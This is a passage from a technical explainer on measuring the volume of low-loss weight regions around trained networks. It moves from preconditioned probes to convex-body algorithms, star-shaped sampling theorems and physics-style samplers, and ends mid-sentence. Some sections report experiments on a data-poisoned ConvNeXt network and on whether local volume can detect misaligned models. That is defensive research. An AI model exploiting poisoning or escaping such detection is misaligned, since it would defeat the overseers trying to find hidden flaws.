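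$$\hat V=\frac{\omega_n}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{r(\hat v_i)^n}{|v_i|^n}.$$

The correction factor is exact if P has a determinant of 1. Directions near $\hat v$ are then |v|ⁿ times as common as they would be in a uniform sample, and dividing by |v|ⁿ cancels the difference. The correction is equivalent to a change of coordinates in which the region has a different shape but the same volume, and $r(\hat v)/|v|$ is the first-exit distance along u.

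The ellipse with semi-axes 1 and 100, half of whose area lies within 0.6 degrees of the long axis, shows how much this can help. Let P multiply by 10 along the long axis and by 0.1 along the short one, so that its determinant is 1. With angles measured from the long axis, three draws give these results:

| Angle of u | Angle of the walk | r | Length of v | r divided by length of v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
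| 0° | 0° | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| 45° | 0.57° | 70.7 | 7.07 | 10 |
| 90° | 90° | 1 | 0.1 | 10 |

Every draw gives 10, so the estimated area is that of a disc of radius 10, which is 314 and exactly right. Half of all walks now start within 0.6 degrees of the long axis. The estimate is also exact for any ellipsoid when P stretches each axis in proportion to its length.

A real region is not a perfect ellipsoid, and nobody knows its axes in advance. Fortunately, the estimate remains unbiased for every P with determinant 1, so Markov's inequality still applies and a badly chosen P will almost never produce a large overestimate. For the ellipsoid in 1,000 dimensions, the typical shortfall with different preconditioners is as follows:

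- With no preconditioner, the estimate is 352 orders of magnitude too small.
- If P stretches each axis in proportion to the square root of its length, the shortfall is 120 orders.
- With stretching in proportion to the full length, it is zero.
- If P stretches the short axes and shrinks the long ones by the same factors, the shortfall grows to about 850 orders.

A researcher can therefore tell which preconditioner is best without knowing the true volume, by seeing which one gives the largest estimate. The ordinary method missed at least as much volume as the preconditioner adds to the estimate. Trying several preconditioners and keeping the largest result weakens the guarantee only slightly. With ten attempts, the chance of a given overestimate is at most ten times as high.

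This comparison depends on the determinant. Multiplying P by 0.99 would leave every walk unchanged but make every v 1% shorter. In a network with a million weights, the estimate would rise by about 4,400 orders of magnitude without any new information about the region.

For a quadratic cost, the ideal P is proportional to the inverse square root of the Hessian. The behavioural region has an advantage here, because the KL divergence from the anchor is zero at the anchor and can't be negative. The anchor is therefore always a minimum, even if it is a saddle point of the training loss. But the Hessian has n² entries, or about 10¹⁵ for Pythia 31M, so Scherlis and Belrose also tried cheaper substitutes:

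- The diagonal of the Hessian has one curvature per weight. They used both the exact diagonal and HesScale, a fast approximation to it.
- Adam, a widely used training algorithm, keeps a running average of the squared gradient of each weight, known as the second moment. It can stand in for the diagonal and costs nothing extra, because training has already computed it.
- Adam also keeps a running average of the gradient itself, the first moment.

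In each case they added a small constant ε to the square root of the curvature before dividing by the result, so that near-zero curvature doesn't produce an enormous stretch.

The versions that need less compute can only stretch the region along the axes of individual weights. If the ellipse in the table were tilted at 45 degrees to those axes, the two diagonal entries of its Hessian would be equal. A diagonal preconditioner would then leave the directions unchanged and would not improve the estimate.

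### Tests on three networks

Scherlis and Belrose tried the method on networks of very different sizes, always with the KL divergence as the cost.

| Network | Weights | Task | Inputs for comparing behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small fully connected network | 4,810 | Handwritten digits | 773 images |
| ConvNeXt Atto, modified for small images | 3.4 million | CIFAR-10 photographs | 1,024 images |
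| Pythia 31M | 31 million | Predicting text | 20 passages (10,926 tokens) |

On the smallest network, they were able to compare all the preconditioners, using 3,000 directions for each. For each preconditioner, they chose the ε that gave the largest estimate. The exact diagonal, HesScale and Adam's second moment gave very similar estimates, all much larger than the ordinary method's. The estimate from Adam's first moment fell in between.

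The full Hessian did hardly better than no preconditioner. This is surprising, because the full Hessian should be perfect for an ellipsoid, while the diagonal ignores any tilt. Scherlis and Belrose suggest that the directions that are flattest close to the anchor may be slightly misaligned with the directions in which the region extends furthest. They say it is unclear why restricting the stretch to the axes of individual weights would help so much. The result suggests that the ellipsoid is a poor guide to the shape of the region, even in a network with fewer than 5,000 weights. It also means that a more accurate Hessian won't necessarily bring the estimate closer to the truth.

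For the two larger networks, Scherlis and Belrose used Adam's second moment for preconditioning and sampled 1,000 directions. In both networks, the preconditioned estimates varied less from one direction to the next and were several standard deviations above most of the ordinary estimates. Scherlis and Belrose therefore think that drawing more directions alone could not feasibly produce the same result.

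The ordinary method can give very different estimates for the same network, depending on which directions it samples. In one sample for the normally trained ConvNeXt network, a single direction gave a value so large that it dominated the estimate and nearly reached the bulk of the preconditioned values. Another sample of the same size might easily have missed that direction and given a much smaller estimate.

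The volume estimate for Pythia 31M implies an information content of about 39 bits per weight, though computers commonly store a weight in 32 bits or fewer. Either the estimate is far below the true local volume, or the initialization distribution gives a very low probability to weights as large as the trained ones, or both. The total information content alone isn't enough to tell which.

### Changing the threshold

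If the cost is a quadratic bowl, the first-exit distance grows with the square root of the threshold, and the volume grows as the threshold to the power n/2. Scherlis and Belrose found roughly this relation for Pythia 31M. Raising that model's threshold tenfold increases the volume by about 15 million orders of magnitude, so an estimate means little without its threshold. The relation was similar for ConvNeXt at thresholds between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻² nats.

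Scherlis and Belrose doubt that the regions really are bowl-shaped, because the exponent conflicts with measurements of the local learning coefficient, a quantity from singular learning theory, which studies models with redundant parameters. The coefficient is the exponent that relates volume to threshold when the threshold is very small, and it equals n/2 if every direction at the minimum is curved. They suspect that their own method causes the disagreement, because an estimate from a small sample is almost insensitive to very flat directions.

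For example, suppose the cost is quadratic along half of the n axes, while along the other half the region has a large width that doesn't depend on the threshold. Only the first half contributes to the growth in volume, so the true exponent is n/4. A random direction has about half of its squared length along the curved axes, and a walk leaves the region when it has gone too far along them. The first-exit distance therefore grows with the square root of the threshold, and raising it to the power n gives an exponent of n/2, the same as if the cost were quadratic along every axis.

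The method also has problems at very high and very low thresholds. At thresholds of 10 nats or more, the Adam preconditioner began to fail for Pythia, and a larger ε only partly fixed this. For ConvNeXt, it failed at lower thresholds. One likely reason is that gradients collected during training don't describe the cost so far from the anchor. At 10⁻⁶ nats, the measured volume of a poisoned ConvNeXt network collapsed. Scherlis and Belrose did not investigate this in detail, but they suspect rounding errors. Such small differences in behaviour are hard to compute accurately, and Markov's inequality doesn't account for the resulting errors in the distances.

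### Training and poisoning

Scherlis and Belrose expected the local volume to fall during training, since a network that has learned more should take more information to describe. For Pythia 31M, the volume dropped quickly at first, then declined smoothly and roughly exponentially. The preconditioned estimates were modestly larger than the ordinary ones throughout, but followed a parallel trend. EleutherAI later found that the volume also generally declined in small networks learning modular addition, although the final volumes did not predict how well different designs learned.

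They also trained a poisoned ConvNeXt network using Huang and colleagues' method. At the end of training, it had a smaller local volume than the normal network, with or without the preconditioner. This extends the earlier result to a behavioural region and fits the volume hypothesis.

The poisoned network instead had the larger volume for much of training, until about step 30,000, when its validation and poison losses began to diverge strongly. Scherlis and Belrose explain that the poison at first only slows learning, which leaves the network simpler. Later the network overfits, fitting its training examples in a way that fails on new ones, and its volume falls below that of the normal network. This explanation is plausible, but it means that a larger volume can also indicate that a network has learned less. Volumes are easier to interpret when the networks fit their training data about equally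 well.

Scherlis and Belrose write that it is "still unclear how close our estimates are to the ground truth". They take the decline in estimated volume during training and the smaller estimate for the poisoned network as evidence that the estimates at least correlate with the true local volume. However, this reasoning assumes that the true volume behaves as they expected, and for the poisoned network that expectation is part of the volume hypothesis they set out to test. Average curvature could explain both results equally well. If a network becomes more sensitive to most changes in its weights, first-exit distances get shorter in almost every direction, and the estimate falls even if rare flat directions keep the true volume large.

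If a preconditioner raises the estimate, the earlier figure was too low, but the increase doesn't show how much volume is still missing. Scherlis and Belrose propose finding better directions with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which adds random noise to gradient descent so that the weights move around within the basin. Later in 2025, EleutherAI announced that it had no current plans to continue this research, partly because local volume had been poor at detecting misaligned models.

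## What algorithms with proven guarantees require

On both earlier views, a probe can miss most of a region's volume. On the third view, a trustworthy estimate needs a sampler, a procedure that starts inside the region and moves in small steps until it reaches the parts that contain most of the volume. Much of the support for this view comes from theoretical computer science, where researchers have studied the easier problem of estimating a convex body's volume since the 1980s. They have proved how much computation this problem needs, and the efficient methods they have found all move around inside the body.

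### What yes-or-no answers can reveal

These methods get information about a body from a membership oracle, which takes a point and returns whether the body contains it. *Computing the Volume is Difficult* (Bárány and Füredi, 1987) also assumes that the body contains a ball of known radius r and lies inside a ball of known radius R. For a neural network, each query compares the cost with the threshold once, as does each step of a random-direction probe.

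Computing the volume exactly is hard even with a full description of the body. *Improved Upper and Lower Bounds for Quantum Convex-Body Volume Estimation* (Zhang, 2026) notes that the problem is #P-hard for polytopes, which are bodies with flat faces, such as cubes. #P is the class of counting problems, such as finding how many solutions a logical formula has. A fast algorithm for a #P-hard problem would give a fast algorithm for every problem in #P.

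Approximating the volume is also infeasible for a deterministic algorithm, which makes no random choices. Elekes (1986) proved in *A geometric inequality and the complexity of computing volume* that the convex hull of m points (the smallest convex set containing them) fills at most $m/2^n$ of any n-dimensional ball that contains the points. Suppose a deterministic algorithm measures a ball with m queries. Replacing the ball with the convex hull of the queried points inside it would leave the answer to every query unchanged, so the algorithm would return the same volume, although the hull's volume is at least $2^n/m$ times smaller. With a million queries in 1,000 dimensions, the two volumes differ by a factor of at least $10^{295}$.

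The inequality has a short proof. Let the ball have radius 1 and be centred at the origin. For each of the m points $x_i$, draw the small ball that has the segment from the origin to $x_i$ as a diameter. Its radius is at most ½, so it fills at most $2^{-n}$ of the large ball. Any point p of the hull is a weighted average of the $x_i$, so the same weighted average of the products $p\cdot(x_i-p)$ is zero, and at least one product is not negative. For that $x_i$, p lies in the corresponding small ball. The m small balls therefore cover the hull.

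Bárány and Füredi strengthened the result. If a polynomial-time deterministic algorithm gives upper and lower bounds on the volume, then for some convex body these bounds differ by a factor of at least $(cn/\log n)^n$, where c is a constant. They point out that an algorithm by László Lovász already achieves a factor of $n^n$ for centrally symmetric bodies, so there is little room for improvement.

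These proofs depend on knowing in advance which points the algorithm will query, so nobody can construct such a body against an algorithm that chooses its points at random. But choosing points at random does not by itself guarantee an accurate estimate. A typical random direction underestimates the volume of the 1,000-dimensional ellipsoid with semi-axes of 1 and 10 by 352 orders of magnitude, even though the ellipsoid is convex.

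### Growing balls

Martin Dyer, Alan Frieze and Ravi Kannan found the first randomized algorithm that gets close to the volume of any convex body in polynomial time. Zhang describes it as a product of volume ratios along a sequence of nested bodies, and notes that all later algorithms follow the same plan. In a common version, the steps are as follows:

1. Choose units so that the body K contains a ball of radius 1 around the origin and lies inside a ball of radius R.
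2. Let $K_i$ be the part of K within a distance of $2^{i/n}$ from the origin. $K_0$ is then the unit ball, whose volume has a formula, and $K_m$ is the whole of K for $m=n\log_2 R$ (rounded up).
3. For each i, use a random walk to draw points almost uniformly from $K_i$. The fraction that lands in $K_{i-1}$ estimates the ratio of the two volumes.
4. Combine the ratios:

$$\operatorname{vol}(K)=\operatorname{vol}(K_0)\prod_{i=1}^{m}\frac{\operatorname{vol}(K_i)}{\operatorname{vol}(K_{i-1})}.$$

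Each of these ratios is at most 2. If any point x in $K_i$ is shrunk towards the origin by a factor of $2^{1/n}$, the new point is still in K, because it lies on the segment from the origin to x, and it is within the smaller ball. So $K_i$ fits inside a copy of $K_{i-1}$ enlarged by $2^{1/n}$ in every direction, which has exactly twice the volume of $K_{i-1}$. At least half of the random points should therefore land in $K_{i-1}$, so a moderate sample is enough to estimate the fraction.

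For the ellipsoid, R is 10 and there are 3,322 phases. The ellipsoid's volume is $10^{500}$ times that of the unit ball, so the ratios have a geometric mean of about 1.41. Errors in the ratios accumulate slowly. With 330,000 independent points per phase, or 1.1 billion in all, the final volume would typically be within 10% of the truth. A probe does much worse because a single draw has to hit directions that make up roughly $10^{-352}$ of the sphere. The growing balls replace that draw with thousands of steps that each succeed at least half of the time.

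The argument about ratios holds for every star domain around the origin, convex or not, because it requires only that the domain contain the segment from the origin to each of its points. The ratios would therefore cause no difficulty for the local volume either. The random walk could still fail to produce points that are close to uniform, which the method requires.

### Bottlenecks and mixing

The simplest walk is the ball walk. At each step, it picks a random point within a small distance δ of its current position and uses the oracle to check whether that point is inside the body. It moves there if so and stays put otherwise. The walk has mixed once its position is almost uniformly distributed over the body, which happens after enough steps from any starting point.

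How long this takes depends mainly on bottlenecks. For example, two long cones with their tips cut off, joined at the cut ends, form a star domain around the centre of the join. The ratios are therefore well behaved, but a random walk in one cone rarely passes through the narrow join into the other.

Convex bodies have no such passages. In 1995, Kannan, Lovász and Miklós Simonovits conjectured that the worst way to divide a convex body is, up to a constant factor, a flat cut. *Presenting a proof of the Kannan-Lovász-Simonovits conjecture* (Bizeul, Klartag and Lehec, 2026) proves it. A convex body can still be much longer in one direction than in others, which slows the walk down. Algorithms deal with this by rounding the body, or changing coordinates so that its variance is about the same in every direction.

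Rounding serves the same purpose as Scherlis and Belrose's preconditioner, but it estimates the body's shape from points the walk has already sampled inside it. The estimate therefore reflects how far the body extends, whereas curvature at the anchor may not.

In a rounded body with variance 1 in every direction, a random walk's steps have to be about $1/\sqrt n$ long, because longer ones too often end outside the body. Each step changes each coordinate by only about $1/n$, so the walk needs about $n^2$ steps to move a distance of 1 along any one coordinate. Estimating the shape takes about $n$ points, which suggests a total of about $n^3$ queries. It took researchers decades to reach that figure for all convex bodies.

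A 1997 algorithm, listed in the survey *The Kannan-Lovász-Simonovits Conjecture* (2018), used about n⁵ queries (ignoring logarithmic factors here and below). Lovász and Santosh Vempala reduced this to n⁴ in 2003. *Gaussian Cooling and O∗(n^3) Algorithms for Volume and Gaussian Volume* (Cousins and Vempala, 2014) replaced the growing balls with Gaussian distributions of growing width, which reduced the count to n³ for bodies that are already well rounded. For other bodies, rounding still took the most queries. *Reducing Isotropy and Volume to KLS* (Jia, Laddha and colleagues, 2020) brought the total for a general convex body down to $n^{3.5}$.

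The current record is from October 2026, when Liu, Stepin and colleagues showed in *Near-Optimal Oracle Bounds for Isotropic Rounding* how to round any convex body with about n³ queries, so that estimating its volume to a relative error ε takes about n³/ε². They replace the ball walk with a simulated particle that travels in straight lines and reflects off the boundary. If the body's largest variance in any direction is κ and it contains a ball of radius 1, a sample takes about $n^2\sqrt{\kappa}$ queries instead of $n^2\kappa$. They also proved that rounding can't take much fewer than n³ queries. The best lower bound they cite for volume is about n², and they note that *A Nearly Quadratic Lower Bound for Linear Optimization over Convex Bodies* (2026) extends such bounds to drawing uniform samples.

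Cousins and Vempala also estimate the standard Gaussian measure of any convex set that contains the unit ball, again with about n³ queries. Their result would apply to the Gaussian-weighted local volume if the Gaussian were centred on the anchor instead of zero, and if the region were convex and extended at least one standard deviation from the anchor in every direction.

### Star-shaped bodies

A low-cost region need not be convex, so a guarantee for star-shaped bodies would be more useful. Chandrasekaran, Dadush and Vempala (2009), in *Thin Partitions*, proved one that depends on the kernel, the set of points from which straight lines inside the body reach every other point. Let η be the share of the body's volume that the kernel fills. Divide a star-shaped body S of diameter D into two parts, $S_1$ and $S_2$, separated by a strip $S_3$ that is at least d wide. Then

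$$\operatorname{vol}(S_3)\;\ge\;\frac{\eta}{4}\cdot\frac{d}{D}\,\min\{\operatorname{vol}(S_1),\operatorname{vol}(S_2)\}.$$

A strip between two large parts must therefore have substantial volume, so the body cannot have a severe bottleneck when η is large. For convex bodies, the same inequality holds without the factor η/4. Chandrasekaran and colleagues used the glued cones to show that the dependence on η is nearly the best possible.

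From this inequality they derived a sampler that needs about

$$\frac{n^3}{\eta^4\varepsilon^2}$$

queries per point, where ε is the allowed distance from the uniform distribution, and a polynomial-time algorithm for the volume follows. If the kernel fills half of the body, the factor $1/\eta^4$ is only 16. At 1% it is 100 million. The sampler also needs a second oracle, which answers whether a point belongs to the kernel. That is easy to provide for some problems, such as the set of points that satisfy at least 8 of 10 linear inequalities, where the kernel is the set that satisfies all 10. For a neural network, nobody knows how to test whether a weight vector has an unobstructed line to every other point of the region.

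Even simple shapes can have a tiny kernel. Take two boxes in n dimensions, both centred on the origin. The first has a half-width of 1 along the first n/2 coordinates and 2 along the rest, and the second has these the other way round. Their union is star-shaped, and its kernel is the cube where they overlap, with a half-width of 1 along every coordinate. Each box has a volume of $2^{n/2}\cdot 4^{n/2}=2^{3n/2}$ and the cube has a volume of $2^n$, so

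$$\eta=\frac{2^n}{2\cdot 2^{3n/2}-2^n}\approx\tfrac12\cdot 2^{-n/2}.$$

In 100 dimensions this is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶, and the factor $1/\eta^4$ in the cost is about 10⁶¹.

The walk is slow here. A walker in the first box can cross to the second only when all of the last 50 coordinates are between about −1 and 1 at once, which is true of one point in 10¹⁵. But staying in one of two equal boxes makes the volume estimate too small by only a factor of 2, which is negligible on the scale of these measurements. The error can be much larger when the boxes are unequal. If the wide sides of the second box have a half-width of 3 instead of 2, then in 1,000 dimensions its volume is 10⁸⁸ times that of the first, and an estimate from a walker stuck in the first box leaves out almost all of the volume.

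The difficulty comes from not knowing that there are two boxes. *Estimating the Volume of a Union of Convex Bodies* (Banerjee, Bal and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm for cases where each convex body has its own oracle. The number of volume estimates and samples it needs grows roughly in proportion to the number of bodies, so it would handle the two boxes easily. A network provides only one oracle for the whole region and no list of convex pieces.

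The kernel condition is very hard to meet in high dimensions. Suppose the kernel has the same shape as the region but is 1% narrower in every direction. With a million weights, it fills $0.99^{1{,}000{,}000}$ of the region's volume, or about one part in $10^{4{,}365}$. To fill even 1% of the volume, the kernel would have to be within 0.0005% of the region's width. The theorem is therefore of little use for large networks unless their regions are almost exactly convex.

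### Beyond star-shaped bodies

The walk isn't necessarily slow when the kernel is tiny. If a cube has a small hole in its middle, no point can be joined to every other point by a straight line within the shape, so the kernel is empty, but the walk can still go around the hole. *The Geometry of Efficient Nonconvex Sampling* (Vempala and Wibisono, 2026) covers such cases with two conditions that don't involve straight lines.

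One is a Poincaré inequality. For every smooth function φ on the region,

$$\operatorname{Var}(\varphi)\le C\;\mathbb{E}\big[\|\nabla\varphi\|^2\big],$$

where the variance and the average are over uniformly random points of the region. The smallest constant C that works measures the worst bottleneck. If two large parts meet only in a narrow neck, φ can be 0 in one part and 1 in the other and change only within the neck. Its variance is then large while its average squared slope is tiny, so C has to be enormous.

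The other condition limits how fast the region grows when one adds a margin around it. If $X_t$ is the set of points within a distance t of the region X, then for all t,

$$\frac{\operatorname{vol}(X_t)}{\operatorname{vol}(X)}\le\alpha\,(1+t\beta)^n.$$

Vempala and Wibisono explain the need for this condition with a cylinder of length 1 and a very small radius. The cylinder has no bottleneck, but a walker has to take tiny steps because almost any larger step would end outside the cylinder. The constant β for this cylinder is about 1 divided by its radius.

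Their algorithm repeats two moves. It first adds Gaussian noise to the current point, which may take it outside the region. It then draws Gaussian points around the new position until one lands inside the region, and gives up if this takes too many tries. For a fixed accuracy, the expected number of queries is about

$$C\,\alpha\,\beta^2\,M\,n^3,$$

where M describes the starting point. The start must be random, with a density nowhere more than M times the uniform density on the region, and when M is small it is called a warm start. The theorem needs no oracle for the kernel, and the cost now grows only with a power of log(1/ε) instead of 1/ε².

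Both conditions can hold for regions that are not star-shaped. Vempala and Wibisono prove that the growth condition still holds after combining regions or cutting holes in them, although the constants may get worse. The two boxes satisfy it with α = β = 1 because both contain the unit ball. They fail the Poincaré condition because the constant in that inequality grows exponentially with n. Some condition of this kind is necessary because sampling from arbitrary nonconvex sets is intractable in the worst case.

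Vempala and Wibisono say that finding a warm start for a nonconvex body remains an open problem. In a star domain, the growing balls might provide one. Each ratio is at most 2, so a uniform point from one phase is a warm start for the next, with M = 2. But every intermediate region would then have to meet the two conditions, and points that are only approximately uniform may not satisfy the strict definition of a warm start.

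### A network with a million weights

The conditions in these theorems are a mixed fit for the region around a trained network:

| Condition | Does the region meet it? |
|---|---|
| Membership oracle | Yes, at the price of one cost calculation per query |
| Bounded size | Not if some weights have no effect, though Gaussian weighting solves this |
| Convexity | Not in general |
| Star domain around the anchor | Yes for the local volume, by definition |
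| Kernel with a substantial share of the volume | Unknown |
| Small Poincaré and growth constants | Unknown |

The whole low-loss region is not convex in general. Swapping two units in a hidden layer, along with their weights, doesn't change the network's output, so the region contains the swapped network as well as the anchor. If the region were convex, it would also contain the point halfway between them. At that point the two units have identical weights and act as a single unit, which usually makes the network worse.

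The star domain around the anchor comes closer to meeting these requirements, although its kernel may contain only the anchor. Testing membership also takes more computation, because a point belongs to the star domain only if the cost stays below the threshold along the whole segment from the anchor to that point. At 100 evaluations per segment, the number Fan and colleagues used per line, each membership test takes 100 passes over the data.

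Even if the region were convex, n³ would be 10¹⁸ queries for a network with a million weights. At a millisecond per pass over the data, they would take about 32 million years, whereas the 50,000 passes that Fan and colleagues used for each measurement would take 50 seconds. For the network with 4,810 weights that Scherlis and Belrose studied, n³ is about 10¹¹, which would take three and a half years at the same speed. Spreading the work over many processors could make that feasible. Without convexity, the bound in the 2026 theorem is about n³ queries for each point, even if its constants are small. The method of growing balls needs more than a million phases for the network with a million weights (unless R is less than twice r), so even one point per phase would take more than 10²⁴ queries.

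The algorithm's steps can also be too small to change weights stored in 32 bits. In the 2026 theorem, the noise added to each weight has a standard deviation of at most $1/(\sqrt2\,\beta\,n^{3/2})$, where n is the number of weights. For a star-shaped region whose kernel contains a ball of radius r, β can be 1/r. Böttcher and Wheeler measured a curvature of about 5,008 in one direction for ResNet-56, and at that curvature the loss rises by 0.1 over a distance of 0.006. With r = 0.006 and a million weights, the noise per weight is about 4 × 10⁻¹². A 32-bit weight of 0.01 can only change in increments of about 10⁻⁹, so rounding would erase nearly all of this movement.

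The lower bound of n² queries leaves room for a faster method, although 10¹² queries would still take 32 years at a millisecond each. That bound also applies to estimates with a small relative error, while someone comparing two networks might accept an error of hundreds of orders of magnitude. Most importantly, the lower bounds apply to methods whose queries return only yes or no, whereas a network also gives the numerical value of its loss and, for a few times as much computation, the slope of the loss with respect to every weight. A sampler that uses slopes could need far fewer queries, but none of the guarantees above covers one for the region around a trained network. Even on a quantum computer, Zhang's algorithm for convex bodies uses about $n^{2.5}$ queries, or 10¹⁵ for a million weights.

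People already run these walks for much less time than the theorems require. Banerjee and colleagues describe software that measures the solution sets of logical formulas over real numbers. It stops each walk after a fixed number of steps because the guaranteed lengths are "prohibitively long". It performs well on benchmarks, but the guarantees do not apply to its results.

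## Samplers that move inside the region

In the 2010s, physicists used random walks to measure basins of attraction with hundreds of dimensions in packings of discs and spheres. They had no proof that the walks had mixed. The method only needs a way to check whether a point is inside the region, so it could also measure the low-loss region around a trained network.

### Weakening a spring

Thermodynamic integration ties a random walker to the anchor with an imaginary spring. If the spring is stiff, the walker stays near the anchor and rarely reaches the boundary, so its positions follow a Gaussian distribution. Without the spring, it moves through the whole region. The integral of the Gaussian has a formula, so the method can find the region's volume by weakening the spring in stages and adding up the changes.

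Xu, Frenkel and Liu (2011), in *Direct determination of the size of basins of attraction of jammed solids*, give a short derivation. Let $x_0$ be the anchor and s the stiffness of the spring, and define

$$Q(s)=\int_{\text{region}} e^{-s|x-x_0|^2/2}\,dx .$$

Q(0) is the volume of the region, and −ln Q(s) is a free energy in the physicists' sense. Its rate of change with s is half the walker's average squared distance from the anchor. Adding up this rate from zero to a large stiffness $s_{\max}$ gives

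$$\ln V=\frac n2\ln\frac{2\pi}{s_{\max}}+\ln f+\frac12\int_0^{s_{\max}}\big\langle |x-x_0|^2\big\rangle_s\,ds .$$

The first term is the logarithm of the integral of the whole Gaussian, and f is the fraction of the Gaussian that lies inside the region. The angle brackets stand for an average over the walker's positions at stiffness s. The calculation has four steps:

1. Choose a stiffness at which most of the Gaussian fits inside the region (more than 90% for Xu and colleagues). Draw points directly from the Gaussian and count how many are inside, which gives f.
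2. Run a walk at each of a series of lower stiffnesses, down to zero. Reject every move that leaves the region. Accept the remaining moves if they go towards the anchor, and with a probability that depends on the spring if they go away from it.
3. Record the average squared distance for each walk.
4. Integrate these averages over the stiffness.

Suppose the region is the interval from −1 to 1, which has length 2. At a stiffness of 16, the Gaussian has a standard deviation of 0.25, so nearly all of it fits inside, and its integral is 0.627. As the spring weakens to zero stiffness, the average squared distance from the center rises from about 0.06 to 0.33. Half the integral of these averages over stiffness is 1.16, and 0.627 times $e^{1.16}$ is 2.00, the length of the interval.

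These averages are easier to estimate than the probe's average of rⁿ because no single rare point dominates them. In the 1,000-dimensional ellipsoid with semi-axes of 1 and 10, a ray in a typical random direction leaves the region 1.41 from the centre. A free walker that has mixed spends nearly all its time about 7.1 from the centre, where most of the volume is.

Xu and colleagues tested the method on packings of 8 to 16 discs, which have 16 to 32 coordinates. They chose up to 100 million starting arrangements at random, let each one settle, and counted how many ended in each stable packing. These frequencies are proportional to basin volume, and they matched the volumes from the spring method. The check is independent because the counts involve no random walk inside a basin. It is possible only in small systems, where every basin is large enough for random starts to find it.

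Martiniani, Schrenk and colleagues (2015), in *Turning intractable counting into sampling*, extended the method to packings of up to 128 spheres, or 381 dimensions with the centre of mass fixed. Each basin took 10 to 300 hours on 15 parallel threads. They stopped each calculation when the statistical error in every walker's average squared distance fell below 5%.

### Packings of 32 spheres

In *Structural analysis of high-dimensional basins of attraction*, the same group studied where a basin's volume lies. They used packings of 32 soft spheres, whose basins have 93 dimensions. Spheres of nearly equal size formed a perfect crystal, and a wider spread of sizes made the packing disordered.

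They used 31 walkers. About half had ordinary springs, and the others had springs that pushed them away from the anchor, so that they explored the outer parts of the basin. A statistical method called MBAR, which also estimates its own uncertainty, converted all the recorded positions into a volume. The volumes agreed very well with those from thermodynamic integration, but the thermodynamic integration apparently used the same walks, without the outward-pushed walkers. The agreement supports the conversion from positions to volumes, but both results would be wrong if the walkers had missed part of the basin.

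The crystals' basins were almost spherical around the minimum. In disordered packings, most of the basin's volume was at distances where only about one point in 10³⁰ on the surrounding shell belonged to the basin. A random direction that stays inside the basin out to such a distance must pass through one of those rare points, so at most about one direction in 10³⁰ reaches that far. With 3,000 directions, the number Huang and colleagues used for networks, the chance of finding even one is at most about 3 in 10²⁷.

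This can happen even when the basin has a simple shape. The paper compares the basins with a 93-dimensional cube, measured from its centre and from a corner. From the corner, the cube gave a curve much like those of the disordered packings. Only one direction in 2⁹³, or about 10²⁸, points from a corner into the cube, although a straight line connects the corner to every point inside. The finding is therefore compatible with either a convex basin whose anchor is far from the middle or a basin with tentacles.

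### Networks with about 2,500 weights

In *Dataset Complexity Shapes Finite-Distance Loss Geometry in Neural Networks*, Bae and Jeong (2026) applied a sampler of this kind to neural networks. The networks that sorted points in a plane into two classes had 2,545 weights, and those that classified shrunken images of handwritten digits had 2,461. Each network had 512 training examples and classified all of them correctly at the anchor.

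They did not set a threshold. At each distance from the anchor, they averaged a weight that falls smoothly as the loss rises:

$$\phi(r)=\frac1n\ln\Big\langle e^{-100\,L(\theta+\sqrt n\,r\,u)}\Big\rangle_u .$$

Here θ is the anchor, u is a random unit vector and L is the training loss plus a small penalty on large weights. The distance r is the root-mean-square change per weight. Bae and Jeong call φ the local entropy, which measures what share of a shell consists of good networks and leaves out the growth of the shell.

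Uniformly random directions are inefficient here, as in a volume estimate, because they can miss the rare directions that dominate the average. If almost every direction on a shell has a loss of 0.5, each contributes $e^{-50}$ to the average. A direction with a loss of 0.1 contributes $e^{-10}$, about 10¹⁷ times as much. If one direction in 10¹⁶ had a loss this low, these directions would dominate the average, but an ordinary sample would include none of them.

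Bae and Jeong used sequential Monte Carlo, which introduces the loss gradually:

1. Draw a set of directions, called particles, with a slight preference for smaller weights. This preference accounts exactly for the penalty term.
2. Raise the influence of the training loss a little and reweight the particles, so that those with a lower loss count for more. Record the average reweighting factor.
3. If a few particles have come to dominate, copy the heavy ones and drop the light ones.
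4. Propose a small random turn for each particle, and accept or reject it by a rule that preserves the current distribution.
5. Repeat until the loss has its full influence, then multiply the recorded factors.

The size of each increase depends on how uneven it would make the weights. As with the growing balls, the product replaces one very rare event with many fairly likely ones.

To check the sampler, Bae and Jeong applied it to perceptrons, classifiers with a single layer of weights. For random Gaussian data, the replica method from the physics of disordered materials predicts the local entropy in the limit of infinitely many weights. They tested perceptrons with 40, 80, 160 and 320 weights, and the estimates approached the prediction as the number of weights grew. Perceptrons are easier to sample than the networks because their loss is convex, so it has no separate valleys. They also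 used more particles at each distance for the perceptrons (32,768) than for the networks (1,024).

In the networks, the share of good weights fell most steeply within an inner range of distances from the anchor and changed much less further out. When examples with different labels were thoroughly mixed, the inner drop was deeper and often happened closer to the anchor. With completely random labels on the digit images, the share rose again over an intermediate range.

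A single radius or flatness number can't describe this pattern. Suppose two networks have the same share of good weights at r = 1, but in one nearly all of the drop to that share happened before r = 0.2, while in the other the drop was gradual. A measurement at r = 1 would be the same for both, and a total volume combines all distances into one number.

Curvature at the anchor is not enough either. Bae and Jeong show this with −φ′(r)/r, the rate of decline divided by distance. In a quadratic bowl, this is constant if the curvature is the same in every direction. Otherwise it falls with distance, because the flatter directions increasingly dominate the average. In the trained networks it first rose and then fell. A quadratic bowl cannot produce the rise, so the loss must climb faster at some distances than the Hessian at the anchor predicts.

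Bae and Jeong accepted the first checkpoint that classified every example correctly, so the anchors may not have been true minima and the loss could still slope in some direction. They repeated part of the analysis for the digit images using pairs of opposite steps, which cancels any slope, and the response to a step of a given size still strengthened with distance. It peaked at r = 0.20 with the true labels and at r = 0.12 with random labels. The increase was about eight times as large with random labels.

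### The local learning coefficient

For larger networks, researchers mostly use samplers to estimate the local learning coefficient. If V(c) is the volume of nearby weights with a loss no more than c above the minimum, the coefficient is the exponent λ in

$$V(c)\approx A\,c^{\lambda},$$

which holds for small c apart from a possible logarithmic factor. With one weight and a loss of w², the region extends √c to each side, so λ is ½. With a loss of w⁴ it extends to the fourth root of c, so λ is ¼. Flatter directions make the coefficient smaller.

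The estimator uses points sampled with a density proportional to $e^{-\beta L}$, where a larger β favours low losses more strongly. The amount of volume with an excess loss close to c is proportional to $c^{\lambda-1}$, so among the sampled points the excess loss has a density proportional to $c^{\lambda-1}e^{-\beta c}$. This is a gamma distribution with mean λ/β. Multiplying the average excess loss by β therefore gives an estimate of the coefficient:

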